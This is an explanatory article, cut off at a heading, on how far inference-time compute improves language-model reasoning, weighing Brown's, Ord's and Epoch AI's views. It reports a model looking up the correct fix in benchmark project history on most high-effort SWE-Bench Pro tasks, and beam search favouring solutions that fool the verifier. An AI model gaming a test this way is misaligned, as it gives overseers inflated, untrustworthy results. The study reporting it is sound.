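# How far inference-time compute can carry AI reasoning: the case for and the case against

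## What inference compute is and how to read its scaling curves

Inference compute is the computation a trained AI model uses while it works on a task, as distinct from the computation used to train it. Many papers call it test-time compute. A language model usually does better on hard questions, without retraining, when it uses more inference compute by writing out longer reasoning or trying the same problem many times.

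Researchers agree on that much, but they disagree about how far scores can rise this way at an affordable cost. Noam Brown works at OpenAI, whose models made the approach famous. In *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides for a Stanford course, he sees plenty of room to go further. The philosopher Toby Ord objects in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an essay from October 2025, that users must pay for the extra thinking again every time they want the better answer. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, counters that the price of reaching any given level of ability falls rapidly. Much of the disagreement rests on a few charts with an unusual horizontal axis.

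### Training compute and inference compute

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often only part of a word, and it produces them one at a time. *Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) estimates that each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), plus an amount that grows with the length of the text so far. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore does at least 16 billion operations per token, and an answer ten times as long takes at least ten times as much computation. That is why people measure inference compute in tokens, or in cost per task, which is the dollar price of the tokens a model uses on one problem in a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems).

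Training compute is the compute a developer uses before releasing a model. It includes pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The developer pays for training once, so the cost per answer falls as the model answers more questions. If training costs $100 million and the model answers ten billion questions, training adds one cent to each answer. Another ten billion questions bring that down to half a cent. Inference compute has a marginal cost for every query, as Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*. If the model used a dollar's worth of tokens on each question, inference for the first ten billion questions would cost ten billion dollars.

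For a long time, the recurring cost of running a language model was small. A ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a cent, according to Noam Brown. Then developers began to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They are trained by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries a problem, something checks the result, and the training adjusts the model towards the attempts that succeeded. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made 16 attempts at each question during training, and its answers became both longer and more accurate as training went on.

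According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's reasoning model o1, such a model learns to use the extra length to catch its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and drop approaches that aren't working. RL counts as training compute because the developer runs it before release. At first it was a small part of the total. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip), or 3.75% of its pre-training compute.

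### One long attempt or many parallel ones

A model can use a larger compute budget for one long attempt, extending its chain of thought or revising a draft. Or it can make many independent attempts and submit one of the results. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, call this a choice between depth and breadth, with hybrids that search over partial solutions.

Longer reasoning takes more time, because a model generates tokens one after another. ARC Prize, the organisation behind a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI, found that o1 needed 70 hours for 400 of them, compared with 30 minutes for two models without o1's trained reasoning. Separate attempts can run at the same time, though Noam Brown considers them a less efficient use of compute. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) offers an intuition for when to use each approach: the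 first draft on an easy problem is probably on the right track and needs only refinement, while a hard problem may require several quite different attempts.

Whether one long run or several short ones works better also depends on the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length, using the same total number of tokens, for six leading models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, at least one of the ten short runs found the correct answer to 61% of the questions, compared with 42% for the single long run. On twelve problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, the figures were 65% for the short runs and 63% for the long one, and three of the newer models did worse when the budget was split.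 The FrontierMath results are less reliable because they come from only twelve problems.

These percentages measure coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of many attempts is correct. Coverage overstates what a user gets, because a user with ten answers may have no way to tell which is right. It is also easy to raise. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, would reach full coverage with unlimited attempts.

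Turning coverage into a usable score requires a way to choose among the candidate answers. A verifier, which is a program or second model that scores candidate answers or steps, can guide that choice. The verifier may be a set of tests for computer code or a proof checker for a formal proof. In these cases, generating a correct answer is nearly enough, because the verifier can identify it. Where no such check exists, developers train a scoring model or fall back on a majority vote, which selects the most common answer.

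More attempts can't raise a vote's score past a certain limit. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The vote could go either way with ten attempts, but with a thousand the wrong answer will almost certainly win. As attempts increase, the vote's score therefore settles at the share of problems on which the right answer is the most common one. Brown and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest gain from any of their selection methods, which included votes and scoring models, was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

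Selection can improve results more when the model is stronger and the scorer is better. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong US high-school students, OpenAI reports that o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scorer ranked 1,000 attempts. The vote used 64 times the compute of a single attempt and gained nine points out of a possible 26.

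### The o1 chart

The same announcement included two side-by-side scatter plots that gave rise to much of the later argument. Both show o1's accuracy on the AIME with one attempt per problem (pass@1), plotted against RL compute on the left and inference compute on the right. In both plots, accuracy rises in a nearly straight line. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so equal steps along them multiply compute by equal factors, and OpenAI left the numbers off these axes.

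A reader can still recover part of the scale. Ord takes each panel to span almost exactly a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 80% in the inference panel and from about 33% to 66% in the RL panel. He bases an argument about the limits of RL on this difference in slope. The chart doesn't show the absolute amount of compute, however. The dots would look the same whether spending rose from one cent to one dollar per problem or from ten dollars to a thousand.

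### The arithmetic of a log-x chart

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord proposed the name "log-x chart" for a picture of this kind; he thinks that it flatters the models. A straight line on a log-x chart has the equation

score = a + b × log10(compute)

where a is the score at one unit of compute and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. Solving for the compute gives 10 to the power (score − a)/b. The score sits in the exponent, so every extra point multiplies the bill.

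Suppose a hypothetical model scores 20% at $1 per task, 50% at $10 and 80% at $100. Here a is 20 and b is 30, about the slope that Ord reads off o1's inference panel. Doubling the budget adds 30 × log10(2), or about 9 points, whether it goes from $1 to $2 or from $50 to $100. Each additional point raises the cost by about 8%, which is 8 cents going from 20% to 21%, about $0.80 from 50% to 51%, and about $7.40 from 79% to 80%. The gain per doubling is therefore constant, but the price per point rises steeply. Which of these a reader notices will depend on whether they expect budgets to keep doubling or have to pay for the next point.

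A percentage point of accuracy also represents different amounts of ability at different scores. Liu and colleagues note that a model at 80% may find one more point much harder to gain than a model at 50% finds ten. They therefore use Elo ratings, the system used in chess, which depend only on how often one entrant beats another. They prove that Elo rises in an exactly straight line against the logarithm of the number of independent attempts, provided that a judge can always pick out the best attempt. Suppose n attempts are pooled with m others of the same kind. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best in the pool, so the best of the n beats the best of the m with odds of n to m. Elo converts odds into points as 400 × log10(odds), so making ten times as many attempts always gains 400 points. Since plain repetition already gives logarithmic returns, a more sophisticated method is worthwhile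 only if its rating rises faster than that.

### Why the line must bend

The invented line cannot continue indefinitely in either direction. It reaches 100% at $464, would be at 110% at $1,000, and would be below zero at ten cents. A real curve has to flatten at both ends, forming an S shape.

Repeated attempts help explain the shape of these curves. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, it solves it at least once in N tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 1%, that gives 1% after one try, 10% after ten, 63% after a hundred and near certainty after a thousand, which is an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic axis. A benchmark averages many such curves, one for each problem. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that coverage at N attempts, the share of problems solved at least once, depends above all on the problems with a success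 rate of around 1/N. The average climbs steadily while every tenfold increase in attempts brings more of these problems within reach, and levels off when few are left. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a similar explanation for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. Each larger budget lets them complete more of the tasks that need more compute.

Khatri and colleagues fit RL results with an S-curve whose formula serves here too:

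score = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

C is the compute, and R0 is the score at the bottom of the curve. A is the plateau, where more compute no longer raises the score. Cmid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets the steepness. With R0 = 0, A = 100%, Cmid = $10 and B of about 0.6, the curve runs through the same three points as the invented line.

| Cost per task | Straight line | S-curve |
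|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | −10% | 6% |
| $1 | 20% | 20% |
| $3 | 34% | 33% |
| $10 | 50% | 50% |
| $30 | 64% | 66% |
| $100 | 80% | 80% |
| $1,000 | 110% | 94% |

Between $1 and $100, the two curves always differ by less than two points, which is less than a third of the value of one problem in a contest of fifteen. Cheng and colleagues had the same difficulty with RL compute when they fitted a line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two training runs. They could often hardly tell the two fits apart. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the line, but the run on mathematics and code fell increasingly below it. A straight stretch on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis is therefore weak evidence about where the plateau lies.

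The curve can plateau below 100%, as the majority vote shows. McFadyen and colleagues look for a plateau by measuring the slope at the end of the tested range. They call the remaining growth weak when the slope is below one point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means the second half of the budget added less than about 0.3 points. They warn that a time limit or a cap on the number of turns can also flatten the curve. AISI stresses that if the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound.

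### How a better model changes the curve

A better model can shift the curve to the left, steepen it or raise its plateau.

Shifting the curve left, to a smaller Cmid, divides the price of every score by the same factor. If the invented model became three times cheaper to run, 50% would cost $3.33 instead of $10, and 80% would cost $33 instead of $100. Brown and colleagues found this pattern when they plotted coverage for models of different sizes from one family. The S-curves had similar slopes but different positions along the axis.

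A steeper curve saves more money at higher target scores. Suppose the invented model still scores 20% at $1 but gains 60 points, instead of 30, for each tenfold increase in spending. Reaching 50% then costs about $3.16 instead of $10, and reaching 80% costs $10 instead of $100. Forethought gives the example of alpha-beta pruning, which game-playing programs use to skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. It halves the exponent in the computation needed to look ahead, which doubles the slope on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis.

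A higher plateau allows scores that no amount of compute could reach before. In their RL experiments, Khatri and colleagues raised the estimated plateau from 52% to 61% by doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer at higher precision. A more efficient way of organising the training runs, by contrast, mostly brought the model to a similar plateau sooner.

All three changes can look alike on a chart with few data points, because each appears as higher scores. The scores of two models tested at different budgets may even lie on a single curve. Ord raised this possibility about the ARC-AGI scores of o1 and its successor o3. To tell the changes apart, an evaluator has to run both models over the same range of budgets.

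## The case that more inference compute keeps improving reasoning

In August 2024, a month before OpenAI published the o1 chart, Snell and colleagues tested whether extra inference compute could substitute for a bigger model. They found that it could on easy and medium-difficulty questions, but not on the hardest ones. Much of the later debate is about whether this limit will persist as models improve.

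### Search and revision with a fixed model

The researchers tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, on 500 questions from the MATH benchmark. They chose mathematics because they expected extra compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the hard part is drawing inferences from it. Their baseline was best-of-N, in which the model writes N complete answers and a verifier picks one. They then looked for better ways to use the same amount of compute.

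One method was search guided by a verifier, which was trained to score each step of a solution by estimating how often the model would reach the right answer from there. In beam search, the model writes many possible first steps, the program keeps those with the highest scores, and the model writes several continuations of each, repeating for up to 40 rounds. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N on small compute budgets. On large ones its advantage shrank and often reversed, because the search found solutions that scored well without being right, such as ones padded with repetitive steps or cut down to one or two steps. A version that looked several steps ahead before each choice used more compute and generally did worse.

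The other method was to have the model revise its own answers. Prompting models to correct themselves mostly fails, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Its accuracy kept rising beyond four revisions. But it also changed about 38% of its correct answers back to wrong ones, so the method still needed a verifier or a vote to choose among the answers.

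The best method depends on how hard the question is. The researchers sorted the questions into five equal groups by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. Beam search became less accurate with a bigger budget in the two easiest groups, but it consistently beat best-of-N in the third and fourth. When the model revised its answers, one long chain of drafts worked best on easy questions, and several shorter chains worked best on harder ones. The "compute-optimal" rule is to use the best method for a question's difficulty group and the available budget. The researchers chose the methods on half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

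With this rule, search with 16 answers came close to the accuracy of best-of-N with 64, and revisions with 64 answers did better than best-of-N with 256, so both used a quarter of the compute. The paper reports a saving of more than fourfold in its abstract but of up to fourfold in its detailed results. Neither figure includes the compute used to estimate how hard each question is, which took 2,048 answers per question. The result shows how much compute a good allocation could save, but a user would first need a way to judge difficulty with little compute.

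Later work on other models supports the claim that more inference compute improves reasoning. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, using a well-chosen strategy for spending inference compute, beat one with 405 billion on a 500-question version of MATH. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared strategies on eight open models and four sets of reasoning problems. No strategy was best in every case, but for each type of model, the best strategy's score kept rising with the compute budget.

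### Inference compute against a larger model

Snell and colleagues also compared their model with one about 14 times larger, at equal total computation. They counted six operations per parameter for each token of pre-training, against two for inference. A model with M times as many parameters multiplies both costs by M. A developer who keeps the small model instead saves most of the pre-training cost and can use the savings for inference. For the totals to match, the small model can multiply its inference compute by

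M + 3 × (M − 1) × (pre-training tokens / inference tokens)

The last ratio strongly affects how much compute the small model can use. With M = 14, a developer who expects to generate 0.16 inference tokens for every pre-training token can give the small model about 258 times as much compute on each question. The factor falls to 63 at 0.79 inference tokens per pre-training token and to 16 at 22, because the savings from pre-training are spread over more answers.

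Snell and colleagues tested all three ratios. The small model usually did better on easy and medium questions, and when the developer expected to run little inference, while the larger model usually did better on hard questions or under heavy use. But the larger model gave only one answer per question, so the experiment doesn't show how the two would compare if both had extra inference compute.

In the hardest group, no method made much progress at any budget. A verifier can select a correct answer only if the model sometimes writes one, and on these questions the model almost never did. But the groups reflect this particular model's success rate. A better model would solve some of the same questions one time in twenty, and search or repeated attempts could then find correct answers. More pre-training is one way to get a better model, but in his doctoral thesis, *Moving Computation From Pretraining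 to Test-time*, Snell (2026) writes that performance on the hardest reasoning tasks improves "far too slowly" with pre-training alone.

### Does the plateau recede as models improve?

Noam Brown thinks more inference compute keeps improving reasoning. Shurui Liu's notes on his Stanford lecture, *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, compare reasoning models with poker and Go programs, which made large gains by searching when they had a decision to make. Brown's slides for Stanford CS224R (2026) contrast long chains of thought with majority voting, which stopped raising an earlier model's MATH score before 100 samples.

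In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown argues that the more capable models become, the more their performance depends on inference compute. In his view, each generation's performance levels off at a larger budget than the last, and for the best models that budget is more than most people can afford to test. He wants evaluators to publish curves of performance against compute instead of single scores, and developers' safety frameworks to account for users who spend heavily on inference.

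OpenAI's researchers let their 2025 Mathematical Olympiad model run for hours on each problem late in its development. One of them, Hsu, told Scientific American that the extra time "gave surprising gains". Hsu gave no scores for different amounts of compute.

AISI's study has such scores. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, and the model replaced older parts of its reasoning text with a summary when the text grew too long. It could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only an acknowledgement. The researchers also used earlier runs of ten models on two cybersecurity tests.

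AISI's summary reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on software engineering tasks. On mathematics and academic questions, the gain was about 22% with up to 5 million tokens. The technical paper gives much smaller numbers for software, because it counts only the gains beyond the largest budgets that published evaluations typically use:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
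|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column converts the paper's gains, on the assumption that scores rise in a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis. It shows a clear difference between the two software benchmarks. TerminalBench scores gained little only because the budget barely grew, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, while SWE-Bench Pro scores had nearly flattened. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, gains varied so much between models that the averages are a poor guide to any one model.

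These curves also can't go down, because McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solved once any submission is right, even if the model later submits a different answer. Scoring only the first or only the last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it.

HealthBench is the clearest case of an early plateau, since all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. AISI attributes this to extra compute helping most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. McFadyen and colleagues also allow that the questions may depend on medical knowledge that more thinking can't supply, or that the model that graded the answers may not have recognised further improvements.

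Long tasks need large token budgets. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the successful run that used the fewest tokens with the time a skilled human would need. Token use rose with human time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person an hour needs roughly 18 to 60 times as many tokens as one that takes a minute. AISI's round figures of thousands of tokens for a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week rise more steeply than this and are best read as rough orders of magnitude. In one simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

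Newer models gained more from large token budgets. AISI measured cybersecurity tasks by how long they take humans, and estimated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best recent models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend across the past year's models was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models plateaued earlier, while the later ones generally kept improving, as Brown's view predicts.

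Other benchmarks fit his view less well. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern by generation, and every generation plateaued early on HealthBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, when models had no feedback, only one of the six was still improving at 5 million tokens. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. Newer models plateau later on some kinds of task, mostly those where they can test their answers.

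### Gains beyond the budgets used in training

Developers might delay the plateau simply by training models on longer attempts. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes this kind of gain from "compute extrapolation", in which a model keeps improving at lengths beyond those it used in training. For example, a model that never used more than 100,000 tokens in a chain of thought during RL may improve only up to that length, or it may extrapolate and keep improving at a million tokens.

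A single very long training task would blur the distinction, so he sets the boundary at an amount N such that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that use N or less. He then proposes measuring the ceiling, which is the multiple of N at which improvement stops, and the slope, which is the actual gain beyond N divided by the gain predicted from the curve below N. If that curve predicts a rise from 50% at N to 80% at ten times N, and the model reaches 65%, the slope is 0.5.

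Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 lacked compute extrapolation, and that developers began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some domains. He expects higher ceilings in mathematics and cybersecurity, where partial progress is easy to recognise. Better management of long contexts and teams of agents should raise them further.

Moving the plateau costs more without compute extrapolation, because the developer has to pay for longer attempts in training before users can benefit from them. With it, users can get better performance by paying for longer attempts than the developer trained on. Outsiders can rarely tell which case they are seeing, because developers don't publish how much compute their training tasks used. AISI's curves run to 50 million tokens and beyond, but without that number they don't show whether a model is extrapolating.

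### Where extra compute stops helping

AISI's experiments with feedback support Tillman's point about recognising progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 when it was not. Users rarely have the answer key, so the lower figure is more realistic for questions of this kind. Even with feedback, models often stopped making progress before they used up their token budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, 31% of runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer, and only 0.3% because it ran out of tokens.

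Most users control inference compute through a "reasoning effort" setting, which adjusts how much a model thinks. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested these settings on eight models and four benchmarks. Higher effort often raised the overall score, but models also failed some tasks that they had solved at lower effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, solved 76 of 89 TerminalBench tasks at high effort. At the next level up it solved 73, because it solved five more tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high effort.

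This is weaker evidence against inference compute than it first appears, because the researchers ran each of these tasks only once per setting. A model that solves a task 80% of the time will sometimes pass at low effort and fail at high effort even if the setting makes no difference. When the researchers ran another benchmark four times, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance.

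There is stronger evidence that higher effort can waste money. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost of such a task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Some of the improvement at higher effort also came from looking up the answer. The software projects in that benchmark contained their later history, including the correct repair, which Sol looked up on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest setting. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's score at the highest setting fell from 77% to 59%.

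One proposed method starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only if an outside check fails. On TerminalBench, Sol succeeded 88.6% of the time with this method, compared with 83.0% when it always used the highest effort, and the cost was 17% lower. Part of the improvement would come with any second attempt, and the method needs a reliable check, which many users lack.

The harm from long thinking is more obvious on some tasks. *LOLPlay* (2026) tested agents in the video game League of Legends, which carries on while the model thinks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low and medium effort and 6 at high effort, though the experiment could not isolate delay as the cause. More compute can also fail to make up for early mistakes. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that higher spending helped agents on hacking challenges but not reliably on an exercise in investigating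 security logs, where agents often kept searching after they had already missed the vital clue.

Higher effort can also help one model and harm another. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, it raised Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. This may be because a model that misreads an image builds more reasoning on the mistake. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) found that higher effort helped both agents it tested, because they made fewer failed searches. Extra thinking therefore seems to help when a model can find and correct its errors, and it can hurt when the errors feed into the next step.

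### OpenAI's mathematics results

Mathematical proofs are easier to check than most work, and OpenAI's 2026 results look at first like strong evidence that longer thinking improves reasoning. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal frontier model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Most results used, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking compute. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, most also came from a single prompt to a single agent, so they did not depend on a search by many agents.

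The figure of three hours per result excludes time spent on problems that were not solved. If each of the 4,000 problems took three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family of results. The reported cost of an earlier set of ten results has the same omission. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, at OpenAI's prices for Sol. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how much it spent on problems it failed to solve.

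These figures give the cost of the successes, but not how much inference compute contributed to them. Measuring that would require the same model's success rate with, say, twenty minutes per problem, or an older model's success rate with three hours. The ten earlier solutions cost only about $200 each in tokens. Mathematicians could have spent that much per problem on older models, which suggests that better training accounts for much of the success.

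## The case that the gains are expensive and will run short

Toby Ord doubts that developers can keep improving models through training as cheaply as they have since o1. In a series of 2025 essays, he argues that each further gain from inference compute multiplies the cost, that RL has helped mostly by making longer answers useful, and that RL will soon be too expensive to scale much further. Developers would then have to rely on inference compute, which users pay for again with every question.

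### The resemblance to brute force

Ord's January 2025 essay for Forethought starts from the straight line on o1's chart, which plots score against compute on a log scale, so each equal gain in score requires more compute than the last. Computer scientists often treat exponential growth in the resources required as a sign that a problem, or the current approach to it, is intractable. Compute needs also tend to grow this way under brute force, which means repeating a basic method until something works. Ord uses the *Large Language Monkeys* experiments by Brown and colleagues to show what brute force looks like on such a chart.

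These researchers gave a model the same prompt up to 10,000 times per problem, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and no attempt could draw on another. The problems covered school mathematics, competition mathematics, formal proofs, programming contests and software repairs. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, they stopped at 250 attempts to limit the cost. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt, and at least one of its 250 attempts succeeded on 56%, an average gain of about 17 points for each tenfold increase in attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. Ord observes that most of the curves look nearly straight between about 20% and 80%, as o1's does.

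The 56% is coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempted repair worked. The benchmark's own tests could pick out the working repairs, but a developer with a new bug often has no test that would recognise the right fix. Tests can also be wrong. About 11% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent verdicts on the same repair, and on 35 of 122 programming problems the tests rejected solutions that were listed as correct. Better verifiers might close some of the gap on mathematics problems without an automatic check, where voting and scoring models lagged far behind coverage. In a manual review of 105 chains of thought that had led to correct answers in school mathematics, over 90% were judged sound, so a verifier would usually have had valid reasoning to detect.

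A straight line like o1's is therefore no evidence that a model does better than brute force. The line's slope also doesn't show that o1 does no better than brute force, because the slope depends heavily on the benchmark. If every problem had the same small chance of success on each attempt, about seven times as many attempts would raise coverage from 20% to 80%. Real benchmarks require a much larger increase because some of their problems are far harder than others. Ord guesses that o1 beats brute force, since otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop.

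OpenAI's figures for o1 show the same pattern. On the AIME, voting over repeated answers gained about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, while longer thinking gained about 30. But this comparison understates the gains from repetition, because voting started from 74%, where there was less room to improve, and a perfect checker would have scored higher than a vote.

Ord asks developers to publish curves for brute force and for humans alongside those of their models. His example of good scaling comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR varied how much time models and human experts had for machine-learning research tasks, and the human curve rose more steeply than any model's.

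### How much came from longer chains of thought

Before o1, models could not make good use of thirty times as much thinking time. RL made that possible, and it also made models better at any given length of reasoning. Ord tries to separate these two effects using data from Epoch AI in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*.

He compares Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he presumes to be its base model. He draws a trend line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at several token counts and uses it to estimate what the model would have scored with as few tokens as the base model used. The difference between that score and the base model's is the gain at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer chains of thought.

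| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer chains (points) | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the chains grew up to 30 times longer, so an answer cost up to 30 times as much. Ord concedes that the straight trend line exaggerates length's share of the gain on the Mock AIME, where the base model scored close to zero, but he finds that length still accounts for most of the gain under any S-curve. All three results come from a single pair of models. If Sonnet 3.7 also had a better base than he assumes, even less of the gain would be due to RL at equal length.

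Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, whose data he used, present reasoning training as a large algorithmic advance. They fit an S-curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against pre-training compute, and use it to calculate how much pre-training compute a model without reasoning would have needed to match a reasoning model. They estimate that matching o1 on GPQA Diamond would have taken about nine times as much as GPT-4o had. For Sonnet 3.7, their central estimate is about ten times, within a range from one to a hundred. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their base models.

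Ho and Berg attribute the gains roughly equally to training and longer thinking. Their split is more even than Ord's partly because they count everything Sonnet 3.7 gained with its thinking mode off as a gain from training. Even in that mode, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and Ord counts the benefit of those extra tokens as a gain from inference.

Neither way of splitting the gain between RL and longer outputs is the only correct one, because the effect of each depends on the other. If someone had first made the base model write thirty times as much, gained little, and only then applied RL, nearly all the improvement would appear to come from RL. Ho and Berg's reading better explains what made the improvement possible. Ord's is more useful for seeing who pays for it, since most of Sonnet 3.7's gain was available only to users who bought the extra tokens.

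### The 10,000x estimate

Developers could avoid this recurring cost if more RL made models much better without making their reasoning longer. Ord argues in his October 2025 essay that RL scales too poorly for that. In the two panels of o1's performance chart, a hundredfold increase in compute adds about 33 points for RL and 60 for inference, so he describes the RL slope as almost exactly half the inference slope. At half the slope, RL would need twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so matching 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more RL compute.

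The estimate is sensitive to small differences in slope. At 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute, a 60-point gain needs about 4,300 times as much. A second chart, from OpenAI's launch of o3, shows RL raising scores on another version of the AIME from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases. At that rate, a 60-point gain needs about 7,400 times as much. Both figures are close enough to 10,000x for Ord's purposes.

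Ord's other checks compare successive models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as his rule predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on a software benchmark and on GPQA Diamond. The GPT-5 comparison is weak support, because Ord has no figure for that model's RL compute and can say only that another tenfold increase would fit the pattern. Newer models also contain improvements unrelated to RL, so the comparisons may overstate RL's effect.

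Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the 10,000x figure should be taken with "a grain of salt", because Ord reads slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. The missing numbers matter less than Epoch suggests. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the November 2025 paper version of Ord's essay, reproduces a later copy of o1's chart in which OpenAI had marked relative compute, and it confirms that both panels span a factor of 100. The small number of points is still a problem, and so is the narrow range of tests, since OpenAI has published RL curves only for the AIME.

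Epoch AI also objects that better algorithms can make RL scale better. When OpenAI trained o1 and o3, RL was such a small part of the budget that the company had little reason to make it efficient. In the RL experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. Doubling the RL slope on o1's chart would reduce Ord's 10,000x to 100x, the same as for inference compute.

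Those experiments used far less compute than o3, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and they also partly support Ord. With the model and training data fixed, even the best recipe was heading for a plateau at a 61% success rate. Some methods that looked better at small compute budgets fell behind at larger ones, so early gains can be a poor guide to later ones. But a larger base model reached a higher plateau, which suggests that developers can get more out of RL by scaling it together with pre-training. Ord's estimate shows what more compute achieves with the methods of 2024 and early 2025, but it is weak evidence about what better methods or larger base models would add.

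The conversion between inference compute and RL also stops working above a model's plateau. Epoch AI accepts that inference compute is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve. But no amount of inference compute is equivalent to more RL for tasks the model can't solve at any inference budget.

### When RL stops being cheap

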